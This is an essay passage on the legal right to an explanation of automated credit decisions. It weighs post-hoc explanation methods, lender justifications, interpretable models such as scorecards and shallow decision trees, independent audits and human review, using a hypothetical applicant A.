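The law supports some kinds of evidence more strongly than others. The GDPR expressly gives A access to personal data and a right to be heard, but a right to know how 100 other models would have decided depends on a recital and a generous interpretation. What-if access falls between the two. It resembles the CJEU's suggestion about reporting the effect of different data, except that A, rather than the lender, would choose which changes to test.

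### Reasons that a person can dispute

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) calls technical explanations of credit decisions a "regulatory fiction", because a company can formally comply while its customers learn nothing they can use. Górski cites studies in which lawyers and other prospective users did not know how to interpret the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP.

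Górski wants lenders to justify their decisions instead, and distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from how they justify it. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects the two, not to describe the brain activity behind the ruling. A Polish court can consult an expert, but it cannot justify its judgment merely by saying that the expert decided. Similarly, a bank should not justify its decision merely by citing a score. Górski reads the Consumer Credit Directive's right to an explanation as including a justification of this kind.

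For applicant A, the lender would have to say why it gives debt twice as many points as income, and on what evidence. A could dispute those reasons more easily than a SHAP value of 0.458. But a lender can write a persuasive justification that has little to do with how it decided. Górski acknowledges a similar problem with judges, whose personal bias can influence a decision without appearing in the judgment. The CJEU requires an account of the procedure and principles "actually applied", so a justification should accompany an accurate description of the model, not replace it. Górski also suggests that language models could help write justifications, but warns that they can present false information as fact.

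*An Uninterpretable Right* (2025) argues that counterfactuals do not turn a statistical inference into a legitimate decision. It also argues that explanations can help auditors but are not a sufficient legal basis for accountability. *Lost in Translation* (2024) urges regulators to reconsider the right to an explanation altogether.

A systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that the academic literature meant to connect law and explainable AI mostly fails to do so, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). A 2024 paper by Fresz and colleagues had also found that explanation methods do not provide adequate estimates of confidence. Without such an estimate, a person disputing a decision cannot know how much weight to give the explanation.

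### Interpretable models

Rudin would avoid these problems by using a model that people can follow. With the example scorecard, A could correct the debt figure, add up the points again and show that the lender should have approved the loan. The scorecard would not prove that two points is the right number for high debt, but A could see that number and dispute it.

Some newer results also suggest that simple models need not be much less accurate than complex ones. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues found that a linear regression and a random forest performed comparably and agreed on 94% of predictions. On German Credit, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree with three levels that was 73.0% accurate, compared with 68.0% for one with 16 levels.

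The German Credit result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers put no limit on the deep tree and describe it as overfitting, so it is a weak baseline. Because 70% of the applicants in the data are good risks, approving everyone would be 70% accurate. The small tree wrongly refused only 7.1% of good risks, compared with 26.4% for the deep tree. But judging from the published figures, it also approved about 44 of the 60 bad risks in the test set, while the deep tree approved about 27. A lender that loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan might prefer the deep tree, despite its lower accuracy.

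Górski reports that banks tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough, but use the models' interpretability mainly for internal development. Customers benefit only if the bank shows them how the model works. Bordt and colleagues expected interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this in adversarial settings.

Leonelli points out that Rudin's remedy is harder to apply to language models, since nobody can replace one with a decision tree. Leonelli proposes using the language model only to extract facts from documents and leaving the reasoning to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with explicit probabilities. This could suit a lender that needs software to read payslips, but the design is still conceptual, and nobody has yet solved the problem of reliably translating text into the network's variables.

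### Audits and human review

Bordt and colleagues would rather have an independent examiner test the model directly. The examiner must be able to run cases through a bank's model to check whether the bank's explanations match it. With that access, she can ignore the explanations and design her own tests, such as comparing approval rates for men and women on data she chooses.

Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests might resemble certain explanation methods, so they object largely to who runs the method. An examiner who uses SHAP with her own choice of baseline does not have the bank's conflict of interest. But even with the source code and training data, she could not tell which of several reasonable explanations is correct.

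Audits are better at finding patterns than individual mistakes. An examiner could change the recorded sex in 10,000 files and discover discrimination that no single applicant could prove, but she would not notice that the debts listed in A's file belong to someone else.

A human reviewer can correct A's file and take the new job into account. This works only if the reviewer has the authority and time to reach a different conclusion. The reviewer may also work for the lender, in which case the conflict of interest remains. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should mediate when the two sides' interests conflict.

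### What an imperfect explanation can still expose

Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) defends post-hoc explanations, arguing that an algorithm's complexity does not automatically rule out a meaningful explanation.

The case of the Finnish man who learned that he would have got a loan as a woman or a Swedish speaker shows how an explanation can help a person challenge a decision. The explanation gave him grounds to allege discrimination, although it did not show that the lender had misjudged his risk. Górski accepts that an explanation can also reveal age discrimination and that the person can use this in court. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections out of their analysis, so their results do not count against this use of explanations.

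Explanations can also expose wrong data. If A has hardly any debt, a letter that gives high debt as the reason for refusal will prompt A to check the file. But this works only for features the explanation mentions. Suppose the lender recorded A's debt correctly but A's income and credit history wrongly, and would have approved the loan with the right data. The closest counterfactual mentions only debt, so A would have no reason to suspect a mistake. A complete list of the data the lender used would let A find both errors, and it requires no post-hoc method.
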